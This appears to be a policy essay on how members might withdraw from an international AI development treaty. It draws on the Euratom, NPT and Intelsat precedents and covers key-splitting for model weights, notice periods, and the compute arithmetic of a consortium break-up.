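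Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave Euratom and left on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules applied there until the end of that year. Officials used the time to replace Euratom's inspections and agreements. Parliament gave the national nuclear regulator the power to inspect civilian nuclear material, and the regulator recruited and trained inspectors. Britain signed new safeguards agreements with the IAEA in 2018 and nuclear trade agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia. It reached an agreement with Euratom in December 2020. Euratom gave up its legal title to British-owned nuclear material in Britain, and Britain paid for the inspection equipment that Euratom left behind.

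When Britain left Euratom, it lost some influence and had to pay for inspections that it had previously shared with its partners. But nobody gained a dangerous capability, because Britain already had the material, the plants and its own bombs. Euratom had received little beyond inspection rights and legal title, so Britain had little to take back. Leaving a body that had pooled its members' designs and staff would have been much harder.

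### What a treaty can settle in advance

Three months' notice gave other governments little time to respond to North Korea, while Britain's notice period gave it enough time to build a substitute. An AI treaty could require a year or more, but a departing member could collect several generations of models in that time. It should therefore lose access to new research from the day it gives notice. Its duties to accept inspections and limit training should continue, as secrecy duties do for a partner that leaves Urenco.

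An expiry date in a treaty makes members decide periodically whether to continue it. This favours whoever would do best without the treaty, which in AI would probably be the United States. A duty to renegotiate keeps the international body running during the talks, but this favours whoever benefits from the existing terms.

The treaty also needs rules on who keeps which model. If a departing member could take the newest one, the best time to leave would be just after an expensive training run, because the member would have the new model and could avoid paying for the next. The treaty could instead let each member keep the models the body had already released, while newer ones stayed locked.

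Members could also promise to destroy the weights they shared, but inspectors could not confirm that they had done so. A promise to destroy the decryption key would work better. If decryption required six of nine members' key shares, any four members could make the model unrecoverable by destroying theirs, provided that nobody had already made a readable copy.

### MacAskill's deadline

The draft treaty from Forethought has no clause on withdrawal or dissolution. MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions, so he relies on a deadline for negotiating permanent terms, which falls five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Negotiators would have until 2035 if AGI arrived in 2030, but two years if it arrived in 2043.

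The draft sets no consequence for missing the date. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its majority until the talks succeeded. A better clause would change the terms automatically, for example by cutting the American share of the votes from 52 to 40 per cent until members agreed on something else, so that the United States had a reason to finish the talks.

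The starting date is also open to dispute. Under the draft, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived, but the draft does not specify who would appoint the committee. If appointing the committee were an ordinary decision, the United States could choose the experts alone and so influence when the five years began. A fixed calendar date would avoid this problem, but it might fall too early or too late.

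### A break-up just after training

Suppose MacAskill's nine founders have a million chips, half in the United States and 62,500 in each of the other eight countries. They use all of them for 100 days to train their best model. A week later the United States announces that it is leaving.

Splitting the key protects the model least during training, because the chips need readable weights. If the last stage ran in American data centres and nobody has yet encrypted the result and wiped the machines, the United States already has the model. The other eight have an encrypted copy and enough key shares to unlock it, so both sides can use the model. The founders could stop renewing the licences for the project's chips, but the American government could move the model to private companies' chips.

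If the last stage ran abroad, the United States would have one key share and no readable copy of the model. But it could repeat the training with its half of the chips in about 200 days, or sooner if it used private data centres. The other eight could also train a successor in about 200 days if they pooled their chips and kept enough skilled staff, though many of the engineers would probably work for an American contractor.

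One ally alone would need 1,600 days, more than four years. If it waited a year and better methods cut the computation to a third, it would then need 533 days, or about two and a half years including the wait.

The break-up replaces a monopoly with two rivals that have the same model and much the same know-how. The consortium's limit on other training runs lapses with the treaty. Countries that stayed out of the race in return for a share of the benefits lose those benefits, and with them their reason to hold back. This could start a closer race than the one the consortium prevented.

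Terms agreed in advance could reduce the damage from a break-up. Members would encrypt each saved version of the model during training, with inspectors present, and the newest version would stay locked unless six founders agreed to open it. The training limit and inspections would continue for two years after the break-up. The United States might ignore these terms, but its partners would have clear evidence of a breach, which could help them persuade chip suppliers to stop selling to it.

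### How easy leaving should be

An easy exit makes joining safer, because a government that fears exploitation can stop paying and withdraw its staff. It also gives members influence, since the others have to keep them reasonably content. But any member can then threaten to leave whenever it loses a vote, and partners will hesitate to share anything valuable. Members with more chips can also make stronger threats. The United States could take half the chips out of MacAskill's project, while New Zealand would take very few and could not build a frontier model alone.

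If a joint project is hard to leave, its members' promises are more credible, but members could be trapped in a bad arrangement. If an American government used its majority to entrench itself in power, its partners would still be paying for the project and forgoing large training runs of their own. In practice, the barriers to leaving would also bind smaller members more tightly than the United States, which has less to fear from sanctions.

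Letting members leave some duties easily but not others is safer. A member should be able to stop its payments, recall its staff and end its political commitments within months. It should stay bound for years by the training limit, inspections and secrecy, because breaking those endangers countries that never had a vote. Members should also be able to end those duties together, by a large majority that includes most of the founders. This would stop one government from abandoning them alone, or from keeping them in force after nearly all the others had concluded they were harmful.
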